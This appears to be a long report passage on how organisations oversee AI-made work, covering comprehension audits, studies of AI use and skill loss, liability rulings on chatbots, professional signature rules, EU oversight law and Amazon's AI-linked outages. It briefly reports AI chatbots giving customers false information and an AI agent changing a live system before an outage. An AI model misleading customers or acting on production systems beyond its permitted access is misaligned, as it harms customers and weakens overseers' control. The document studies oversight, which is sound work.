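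Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. They are writing about AI research at the leading laboratories, where an undetected fault could end up in a new model. Their demand would be excessive for a change to a button's colour, but the case for it is much stronger when errors are severe or slow to show. Tests and AI reviewers check the work against the request, so they can all pass when the request itself is wrong. Noticing that takes a person who knows what the customer needs and what the system does.

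That person need not read every line. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a response to OpenAI's post published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues that good automated checks should direct human attention to where it matters most, without necessarily eliminating it. According to OpenAI, its customer Exa, a search company, has Codex find opportunities to connect Exa's product with other software, write the code and run the tests, but people still review the result before it ships.

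The billing company could leave most of the invoice page to automated checks and have an engineer read the few lines that decide whether to charge a customer. She also has to know the payment system well enough to notice a missing test, and a comprehension audit could check whether she does.

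## Testing whether the approver understands the work

Before an organisation tests whether its approvers understand AI-made work, it has to decide whether they need to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues, writing about AI laboratories, call approval without comprehension "meaningless". In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that a laboratory can't meet that demand with approvers who don't understand what they are approving.

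An obvious reply is that people have always approved work that rests on things they don't understand. The engineer who approves the late-fee change has probably never read the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, or the ready-made library that handles the dates. A manager signs the accounts on a tax specialist's advice. Few people would call those approvals meaningless. The flat revert rates He and colleagues found also suggest that a company can approve a lot of code with little sign of scrutiny and see no obvious harm.

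### When it is reasonable to rely on others

People usually have good reasons to trust a compiler. They know who makes it, and thousands of other companies run the same version, so somebody else will probably find a fault first. Its makers can also explain how it works and repair it. People can trust a tax specialist for similar reasons, since she has past clients and can explain why she treated an expense as she did.

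AI-made work has some of this support. The agent has a known maker, and a company can build a track record for it by auditing its output. But that record covers the agent's work in general, and the payment function described earlier is new. The billing company is the function's only user, and the company's customers may be the first to discover a fault. Possibly nobody has ever understood the function. The agent can explain it, but the reviewer has to check the explanation too.

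If the submitter understands the function, the approver can rely on her much as he would on a tax specialist. Requiring every approver to understand everything therefore seems too strict. A more reasonable rule is that somebody responsible must understand the work and the approver must have good reason to believe that they do.

Some work requires less understanding from the approver. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says that when code only fetches and displays data, he can try the feature, guess how it works and glance at the code to be sure. But if developers stop understanding the core of a program, they can no longer reason about it confidently, and planning new features gets harder. He and others call this loss of understanding "cognitive debt".

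Willison also relays Margaret-Anne Storey's account of a student team she coached. By the seventh or eighth week, the students couldn't make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

### A proposed minimum

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the minimum understanding a person needs for meaningful oversight. They set it well below the ability to do the work by hand. A developer does not need to memorise how to write each command, but must be able to reason about how the code can fail, what the design is for and what must always remain true. A doctor may use AI to reach a diagnosis, but must be able to list plausible alternatives, spot contradictions and recognise when to escalate.

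An approver who knows only that the payment function retries would not meet such a minimum. They would also need to be able to explain that the company must collect each invoice at most once, and that a retry after a lost reply could collect it twice. They would need to recognize that they can't judge how long the provider stores a key, and ask someone who can.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to fail suddenly. Usually the tests pass and the AI system makes up for what people don't know, but when something unusual happens, somebody has to work out which assumption was wrong. They argue that better AI doesn't remove this risk, because rarer failures give people fewer chances to learn. The argument is plausible, but they illustrate the threshold for adequate understanding with a conceptual graph, which a company can't use to check whether its staff are above it.

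Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a good result for the software, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but people would still have had to diagnose the other two-thirds.

### What using AI does to understanding

The Anthropic employee mentioned earlier, who loses track of the work on days when everything breaks, says in the same report, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." One person's remark doesn't show how common the feeling is, but experiments can test whether AI use reduces understanding.

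Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They gave half the developers, chosen at random, a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. All the developers could use the instructions and search the web. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that ran alongside other functions and a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

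The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the marks, though the paper reports 17%. InfoQ (2026) reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on finding faults, which may be the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

People without AI typically ran into three errors along the way, compared with one for those with it. Shen and Tamkin suspect that working through the errors taught them how the library behaved. They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

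| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
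| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last method looks promising for anyone who has to approve an agent's code, but only two people used it. The developers chose their own methods, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. The random assignment therefore supports only the comparison between having AI and not having it. The participants were also learning a library, and approvers who already know the system may lose less understanding.

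### Does the loss last?

Shen and Tamkin measured about an hour's work, while skills form over months or years. They expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents leave people less to do.

Results from other short experiments are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. That would move an average person down to about the 34th percentile. The loss was mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

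In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask. Still, the performance of those who asked for help overstated what they could do alone, so a manager can't judge an employee's understanding from her AI-assisted work.

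But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that AI access improved students' test scores. One study session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and AI access added about a quarter of that. A smaller gain from AI remained a week later. Some of the initial gain from AI may have come from cheating, since it shrank to 0.15 standard deviations when the researchers excluded students who admitted breaking the test rules.

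*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses signs of AI-style practice in field data to look for longer-term effects, though it calls its AI interpretation "leading but unverified". The evidence so far gives a company reason to check what its approvers understand, but doesn't justify assuming that everyone who uses AI understands less.

### Explain, predict, answer

Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, requires authors to understand their changes, but the rule doesn't show whether they do. The quickest check is to have the submitter or approver explain one choice to the reviewer, as in the sixth step of the code review described earlier. A follow-up question that changes the facts is harder to answer by repeating the agent's explanation. For the payment function, the reviewer might ask, "What would go wrong if we used one key per customer per day?" Someone who understands the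 keys will see that a customer with two invoices due on the same day would pay only one.

In a slightly longer test, the approver predicts the code's output for a new input. Suppose the company charges a 2% late fee on any balance unpaid after a ten-day grace period. A customer owes €200 on 1 March, pays €120 on 8 March and pays the rest on 15 March. Before running the code, the approver predicts a fee of €1.60, which is 2% of €80. The code charges €4, because it takes 2% of the original invoice.

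A mismatch between the approver's prediction and the code's output is useful because it means that either the code has a fault or the approver has misunderstood the rule. Nobody has to judge how well the approver speaks. A correct prediction shows only that the approver can follow this case, so the reviewer should pick an input that the existing tests don't cover. For an email, the reviewer could ask what the customer will be entitled to demand once it arrives.

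A short quiz before merging can test more of the reviewer's understanding. Shen and Tamkin left questions on writing code out of their quiz because syntax errors are easy to correct with AI or a web search. A company could do the same and ask where the code would fail, what a passage does and why the design needs it. The reviewer should write some of the questions herself, because an agent that missed a danger in its own code may also leave it out of the quiz.

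Approvers can easily pass a quiz without understanding the work. If a quiz has four multiple-choice questions with four options each and a pass mark of three, someone who guesses every answer has a 5% chance of passing, and someone who knows two answers and guesses the others has a 44% chance. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In another pilot, participants scrolled between questions to work out the answers. Asking the questions in conversation makes it harder to use AI or to work out answers from other questions.

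The main experiment shows that a quiz can reveal differences in learning. It doesn't show that people who pass one approve fewer faulty changes.

### How a comprehension audit works

A comprehension audit is an oral examination in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without AI help. Bodkin and colleagues designed it for AI laboratories, with auditors who have spent long enough inside the organisation to know its systems. It would run as follows:

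1. The auditors select a contribution, a meaningful piece of work that may include many pull requests. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as rising output with fewer review comments.
2. They prepare without telling the team, reading the code, design documents, test results and records of decisions. They may decide that a meeting is unnecessary and write a short report explaining why, unless they chose the work at random.
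3. They notify the team and arrange a meeting soon enough that people can't make up for what they didn't know. The organisation proposes who attends, and the auditors can add others who did the work.
4. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. People may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
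5. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in a less important area, or gaps left by someone's departure, and sets a deadline for closing them. A serious gap in an important area means failure, however good the other answers were.
6. After a failure, the organisation pauses every release that depends on the work until the auditors verify that the team has put the problem right. Repeated failures can cost the whole unit its permission to release anything.
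7. The team or its managers can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that nobody gains time to study. Any pause continues during the appeal.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, a team's software runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best result. The team lead says the software excludes runs that stop early. A colleague opens the code and finds that it instead gives those runs the median score of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether that has happened. The team fails, even though it explained the overall design well and people had reviewed every change.

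In the other case, an engineer knows that a test score moved six points between two runs. He can list three possible causes but hasn't found the right one, and he can't properly justify discarding the first result. He passes the audit, with recommendations to improve the team's methods, because he knows what he did and what remains unexplained. An audit can pass work that contains a mistake, so a company still needs its other checks.

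### Understanding across a team

At least one person in the responsible group must understand each key aspect of the work, but nobody has to understand all of it. When the only person who understands an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the others about two months to learn it if they want to keep changing it.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) sets a somewhat higher standard, requiring that members of a group be able to find and combine one another's expertise, examine disagreements, and maintain or renew that ability as people come and go. A repository that contains the answer is enough only if people can connect the answer to what they know.

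The payment function shows why engineers need to combine their expertise. One engineer may understand how it retries a charge, and another may understand the nightly job that collects unpaid invoices. Each could answer every question about his own part, yet neither might notice that the job calls the function again with a new key after a lost reply. An auditor should therefore ask them to trace one invoice through both parts together.

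### How many audits to run

An audit programme can look for a widespread loss of understanding without examining everything. Suppose a fraction *f* of contributions would fail an audit, and the company wants a probability *d* of finding at least one failure. As in the earlier calculation for clean audits, the chance that *n* random contributions all pass is (1 − *f*) to the power *n*. The company needs that chance to equal 1 − *d*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

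*n* = ln(1 − *d*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*).

If a quarter of contributions would fail and the company wants a 99% chance of finding one, *n* = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75) = 16.01. It rounds up to 17, because 16 audits fall just short. Rarer failures take many more:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
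| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If one of 17 audits finds a failure, the share of all work that would fail could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 29%, at 95% confidence. If all 17 pass, the company can say with the same confidence only that the share is below about 16%, so there could still be a lot of work that nobody understands.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the company needs 35 audits instead of 17 for the same 99% chance.

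How auditors select contributions matters too. Suppose one of four equally productive teams understands none of its work and the other three understand all of theirs. Auditors who examine 17 contributions picked at random from the whole company will almost certainly find the problem. If they instead pick one team at random and examine 17 of its contributions, they have only a 25% chance of finding it.

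### What could go wrong with audits

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 full audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff's, not counting the auditors' induction. At about 45 auditor hours per audit, 17 audits a quarter would occupy one and a half people full-time, which may be reasonable for a laboratory but is far too much for most billing companies.

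A smaller company could limit audits to work where an error would be severe or slow to appear. A senior engineer from another team might prepare for half a day and then ask questions for an hour. Such an audit would probably miss more gaps, so the company should allow for that if it uses the figures in the table.

People may also rehearse for the audit. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and someone who crams successfully does at least end up understanding the work. But the audit is supposed to establish what people understood when they approved it. Auditors look for evidence of this in documents from that time, but the documents are weak evidence if an agent wrote them. An audit can also underestimate what someone understood, because an engineer who understood a change in March may have forgotten the details by June.

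An oral examination can penalise people who are nervous, disabled or speaking a second language. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for this, give people time, and check their own understanding by repeating each answer back. A company could also let people draw a diagram or trace a case on screen.

The proposal would also ban using audit results in discipline or performance reviews. This would protect people from becoming scapegoats, but colleagues will still notice whose audit stopped a release. Auditors face pressure too. An internal auditor may not want to block a release that managers are waiting for, and an external one may depend on the company for income or access.

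Nobody has yet shown that audits reduce harm. Bodkin and colleagues had not run a pilot when they published their proposal. The pilot they describe would check whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time, and whether the work fits the schedule. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to detect the gaps.

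A company could test its audits by asking an engineer to sit one on code he has never worked on, without telling the auditors. If he passes, the audit is too easy. To learn whether audits protect customers, the company would have to audit some randomly chosen teams and not others, then compare how many errors reach customers from each group. Serious errors may be so rare that one company would need years to see a difference.

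## Who answers when approved work does harm

Suppose the faulty payment function passes review, goes out to everyone and charges 960 customers twice. The company owes those customers a remedy. The employee who approved the function may have to justify that decision to the company, and could lose his job. If he holds a professional licence, he may also have to answer to a licensing body or a court. Different rules govern each of these duties, so settling one does not settle the others.

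### What the organisation owes outsiders

Under vicarious liability, an employer is generally liable for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. A customer harmed by AI-generated work therefore does not have to find out who approved it. In some cases she could sue the employee too, but the company is usually easier to find and better able to pay.

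In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada tried to use the fact that an AI system is not an employee to avoid liability. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date, but linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

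The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it
- Moffatt lost money as a result

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Nor could he see why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest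 interest and fees. (The two ticket prices in his decision add up to $10 more than the total he used, so the damages appear to be $10 too low.)

The decision is often cited, but it settles little. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* remarks that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't be written in small claims court. The claim also depended on negligence, so a company that could show it had taken reasonable care might win a similar case, though Rivers did not say how much care would have been enough.

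A more senior court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026. A chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website told people that the two doctors who run the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had that qualification. The clinic said that it had given the chatbot only accurate information, that a contractor had built it, and that nobody controlled its individual answers. The court held that the clinic had enough control. After the complaint, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter.

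The clinic also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The court disagreed, saying many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer errors than humans. It ordered the clinic to stop making the claims. The order was based on unfair competition law, which does not require proof of carelessness. The court added that a careful business would have expected patients to ask about qualifications and would have prevented the false answers before launch.

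DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the two decisions may show courts moving toward strict liability (liability without fault) for what chatbots say on companies' own websites. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) notes that the Hamm judgment is not yet final.

German courts disagree about liability for AI summaries of other people's pages. In LG München I (2026), a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, Google plans to appeal, and a Berlin court decided in a different context that such summaries are a form of search result, for which Google has only limited liability. This dispute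 matters less for most AI-drafted text, because a company that emails its own customer can hardly claim to be passing on somebody else's words.

DLA Piper found no similar American decision as of June 2026. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to others.

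A promise can also harm a company even if nobody had authority to make it. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that a statement that doesn't change a contract may still mislead a customer or cause the company to miss a legal deadline. If the support employee described earlier had sent the draft that promised a free month, the company might not have owed the month, but it could still have faced a claim from a customer who relied on the promise.

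Human approval does not transfer the company's liability to the approver. Evidence of a real review may help the company if a claim depends on negligence, but it won't help if the company has to return money it should never have taken.

### What the employee owes the employer

The company's liability to a customer does not mean that the approver did anything wrong as an employee. Whether he did depends on his contract and on national employment law, which varies widely.

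In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss an approver over a single missed error, or for no stated reason, unless a contract or a specific law forbids it. In Britain, an employee with enough service can challenge a dismissal as unfair. In misconduct cases, tribunals usually ask whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was at fault, had reasonable grounds for that belief and carried out a reasonable investigation. An employer that checked only who approved the work would have trouble showing that its investigation was reasonable if the approver had forty changes waiting and a manager who tracked the number of merges.

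Employers can sometimes recover money from a careless employee. In the English case *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The House of Lords held that the driver had broken his duty to take reasonable care and had to reimburse his employer. British insurers later agreed not to pursue such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

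German courts divide the loss between employer and employee according to how careless the employee was. Employees pay nothing for slight negligence, part of the loss for ordinary negligence and usually all of it for gross negligence, though courts may reduce the sum if it would ruin them. California generally requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they incur doing their jobs. An approver who overlooks the payment fault is therefore much more likely to be disciplined than to have to pay for the 960 refunds.

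In the Utah case *Garner v. Kadince* (2025), an employer's rules and a profession's rules both applied to the same mistake. An unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT to help draft a petition that cited a case that did not exist, and a lawyer signed it. The firm dismissed the clerk for how he had prepared the petition. The Utah Court of Appeals sanctioned the lawyer because he had signed it, and ordered him to pay the other side's fees for responding to the petition, refund his client and give $1,000 to a legal charity. One case can't show how employers usually treat such errors.

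### Professions that already regulate signatures

Most people who approve AI-made work have no professional licence that could be revoked. But some professions have spent decades deciding what a signature should mean, and they have reached different conclusions, as four American examples show.

Rule 11 of the federal court rules covers lawyers' signatures on filings, and the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how lawyers' professional duties apply to generative AI. The National Society of Professional Engineers has a code of ethics and a board that publishes opinions on test cases. FINRA, which oversees American securities firms, regulates their communications under Rule 2210. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires top executives of public companies to certify financial reports.

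| Who signs | What they must know or do | What support they are owed | What can follow a false or careless signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer, on a court filing | Make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law, and understand the AI tool's abilities and limits | The firm's managers must set policies on AI use, and supervisors must see that staff have training | Court sanctions and professional discipline, up to loss of the licence |
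| A licensed engineer, who seals plans | Be competent in the subject and direct the work | Control over the work, but no guaranteed time or staff | A state licensing board can suspend or revoke the licence |
| A registered principal at a securities firm, who approves material for the public | Hold the right qualification and judge whether the material is fair, balanced and not misleading | The firm must have written supervisory procedures and qualified supervisors | Fines, suspension or a ban from the industry |
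| A public company's chief executive and chief financial officer | Review the report and certify that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood | Internal controls that bring them the important facts, which they must maintain and evaluate themselves | Action by the securities regulator, and criminal charges for knowingly false certification under a related section |

Under Opinion 512, the amount of independent verification required of lawyers depends on the tool and the task, so a summary for internal use may need less than a brief. The opinion is advisory, but courts can enforce Rule 11, and they normally hold a law firm jointly responsible when one of its lawyers breaks that rule. This gives the firm a reason to provide time for checking.

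The engineers' rule is the strictest about when a person must become involved. An engineer may seal only work done under her "responsible charge", meaning she took part from conception to completion and made or directed the engineering decisions. The society says that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them does not meet this standard.

The society's ethics board applied the rule to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer used AI-assisted drafting software to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure, gave them a high-level review and sealed them. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to using the software. Under that standard, an approver who sees a pull request only once it is finished could not seal it, however carefully he read it.

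FINRA accepts review after the writing is finished, and decides when to require it mainly by audience size. A principal must generally approve written material before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer counts as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve in advance. This rule suits work where one error reaches many customers at once, but it would let an AI system send thousands of different replies without prior approval of any of them, and each could contain a different error. The firm would still have a duty to supervise those replies.

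The rule for executives comes closest to accepting approval without full understanding. Chief executives don't read every entry in the accounts, but they have to make sure that the company's controls bring them the important facts, and report on whether those controls work. By contrast, someone who approves code usually has to sign without any power to change the tests, the staffing or the deadline.

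Bodkin and colleagues also question borrowing from such regimes, because nuclear operators and drug manufacturers certify systems whose principles people understand well, while nobody can yet fully explain a modern AI model's behaviour. This objection is serious when a person certifies the model itself, but weaker for the late-fee code, because an engineer can trace what the code does without understanding the model that wrote it.

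### What European law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules on human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that screen job applicants, evaluate employees or decide whether people can have credit. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article does not clearly specify how much understanding this requires.

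Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Companies have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk duties, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to these dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

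Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses AI to generate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The article doesn't say how thorough the review must be, so a publisher might try to rely on a quick approval. The publisher would still hold editorial responsibility for whatever the approver missed.

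Most of the billing company's examples fall outside both articles. The late-fee code, the apology to a customer and an internal sales report are not high-risk uses, and none informs the public on a matter of public interest. Using AI to rate the company's reviewers or to decide which customers could pay in instalments may count as high-risk. A published report on household debt could come under Article 50(4).

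The AI Act may also do little for the person who suffers harm. In the Google case, the Munich court found that the Act let the two publishers complain to a regulator but added nothing else to whatever claims they already had. They won under ordinary German law on harm to a business's reputation.

### When data protection regulators count a person as involved

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve" on each decision.

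European regulators say in their guidelines on automated decisions that a company can't escape the rules on these decisions by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Britain has since put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

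Courts have examined whether human approval was more than a formality. In 2023, Uber told an Amsterdam appeal court that its staff had reviewed its decisions to shut drivers out of its app, but the court was not persuaded that this review had been much more than symbolic. In the same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A lender therefore can't assume that putting an employee's name on a refusal keeps it from counting as automated.

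Approving software once is also different from taking part in each decision it later makes. Suppose an engineer carefully reviews code that decides which customers may pay in instalments. If the code then refuses a customer automatically, no person has considered her circumstances, even though the engineer approved the code. A late fee of €1.60 is unlikely to be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but cutting off someone's electricity over an unpaid bill probably would be.

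### The case against relying on a human overseer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise automated systems. The policies depend on people recognising and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, but the research he reviews suggests that people mostly can't. The supervision therefore offers little protection, and an agency may adopt a flawed system because it believes the supervision makes it safe. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. That person becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

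Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

The experiments described earlier partly support Green's view of human ability. Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through, but law students with an AI assistant caught nearly all the inflated debt claims, so people can oversee some tasks well. These mixed results strengthen his demand for evidence, because an organisation can't tell whether people can oversee its particular task well until it measures their performance.

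The main reply to Green is that somebody has to be able to act. Automated checks stop the failures their designers anticipated. When something else goes wrong, a person has to decide to withdraw the change and tell customers. If everyone shares that duty, each person may assume someone else will act. Experiments by Mosier and colleagues also suggest that people check more when they feel accountable for a decision.

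Both arguments can be right, because an organisation can name someone with the power to stop a release without treating that person's presence as proof that the release is safe. Green's objection is strongest where a manager would never release the system without human oversight but has no evidence that the oversight works. That manager should answer for the decision to use the system, whoever approves its individual outputs.

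People still disagree about whether naming an approver changes what an organisation does or only whom it blames. A company can look for evidence in its own history. If its approvers have never stopped a release, or if the last one who did lost work or status, naming an approver probably does little to protect customers.

### When it is fair to hold an approver to account

An approver's duty is fair only if she can meet the knowledge and control conditions for blame described at the start. Knowledge requires information about the work, the competence to interpret it and the time to examine it, while control requires the power to refuse approval.

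Each of these is necessary because the others can't replace it:

- **Time:** An expert with complete records still can't trace a payment function in one minute.
- **Competence:** A reviewer with a free afternoon may not realise that a new key allows a second charge.
- **Information:** A support employee who can't open the refund ledger can't tell whether anyone has issued the refund.
- **Power to refuse:** An engineer who finds the fault can't protect customers if her manager releases the code anyway.

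European law supports much of this list. Article 26 of the AI Act names competence and authority, and the data protection guidelines add the relevant data. Neither mentions time explicitly, although the "support" in Article 26 could reasonably include it. American court practice is clearer about time, since the official notes to Rule 11 list the time available to the signer among the factors that determine whether an inquiry was reasonable.

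Time is also the easiest condition to check with arithmetic. Forty changes at half an hour each need 20 hours of reading. If an employer gives the approver four hours, he can properly read eight changes. It is fair to hold him accountable for how carefully he read those eight, and for saying that he has not read the other 32. If his manager knows this and releases all 40, the manager should answer for that decision.

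An approver needs protection as well as a "reject" button to be able to refuse work. Licensed professionals get some protection from outside their employer. An engineer can tell her employer that sealing the plans would put her licence at risk, and a junior lawyer remains bound by the profession's rules even when following orders. An ordinary employee has no such rule to cite, so the employer has to make refusal safe. For example, it must not mark down an approver's performance because he held back a change with good reason.

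An approver who lacks one of the four conditions still has a duty to be honest. If he doesn't understand the payment provider's rules, he should say so and ask someone who does. He can fairly be blamed for hiding his ignorance, because his colleagues will rely on his approval. Even with all four conditions, he can read carefully and still miss the fault, as very experienced radiologists did when AI gave them wrong suggestions. His employer can reasonably demand careful work and an honest account of what he checked, but not that he catch every error.

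## Writing the review rule and checking that it is kept

Reviewers can honestly report what they checked only if they know what their employer expects them to check. Press reports describe review rules at Amazon and Docusign, and several open-source projects publish their own.

### The disputed rule at Amazon

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers to a mandatory meeting about a series of outages on its shopping site. According to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that single faults did wide damage, and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes". The Financial Times also reported a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the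 human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon already had ordinary code review. The new rule added a separate approval for AI-assisted work.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the company's statement that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

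Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. But Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the newspaper saw two versions of the meeting document, and that someone deleted the reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting. The public accounts don't settle whether the sign-off rule ever existed.

NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, describes a different measure, a 90-day reset for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. This report and Amazon's denial could both be accurate, because the reset reportedly covered changes made with or without AI.

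### What senior sign-off would have caught

The largest of the outages, on 5 March, led to 6.3 million lost orders, according to the documents NDTV describes. Somebody had released a change without using the formal documentation and approval process. Software that blocks unapproved changes would have stopped the release. Requiring one more signature would not have, because the person skipped the existing process.

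Three days earlier, shoppers had seen wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. The documents listed Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as a contributor. This may be the wiki incident, though Amazon's statement gives no date. A senior engineer who knew the wiki was out of date could have stopped the change, but an engineer who makes a change on an AI system's advice may not think of it as AI-assisted. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocks Amazon for distinguishing bad AI code from bad AI advice. A review rule that covers only AI-written code would not have applied to the wiki incident.

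AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also had an outage in December 2025. Techzine reports that it lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let an AI agent called Kiro make changes. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the outage was limited to one service in one of its 39 regions. According to The Stack, Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for production access. If the agent could already change a running system, reviewing access addresses the cause more directly than sign-off on code would.

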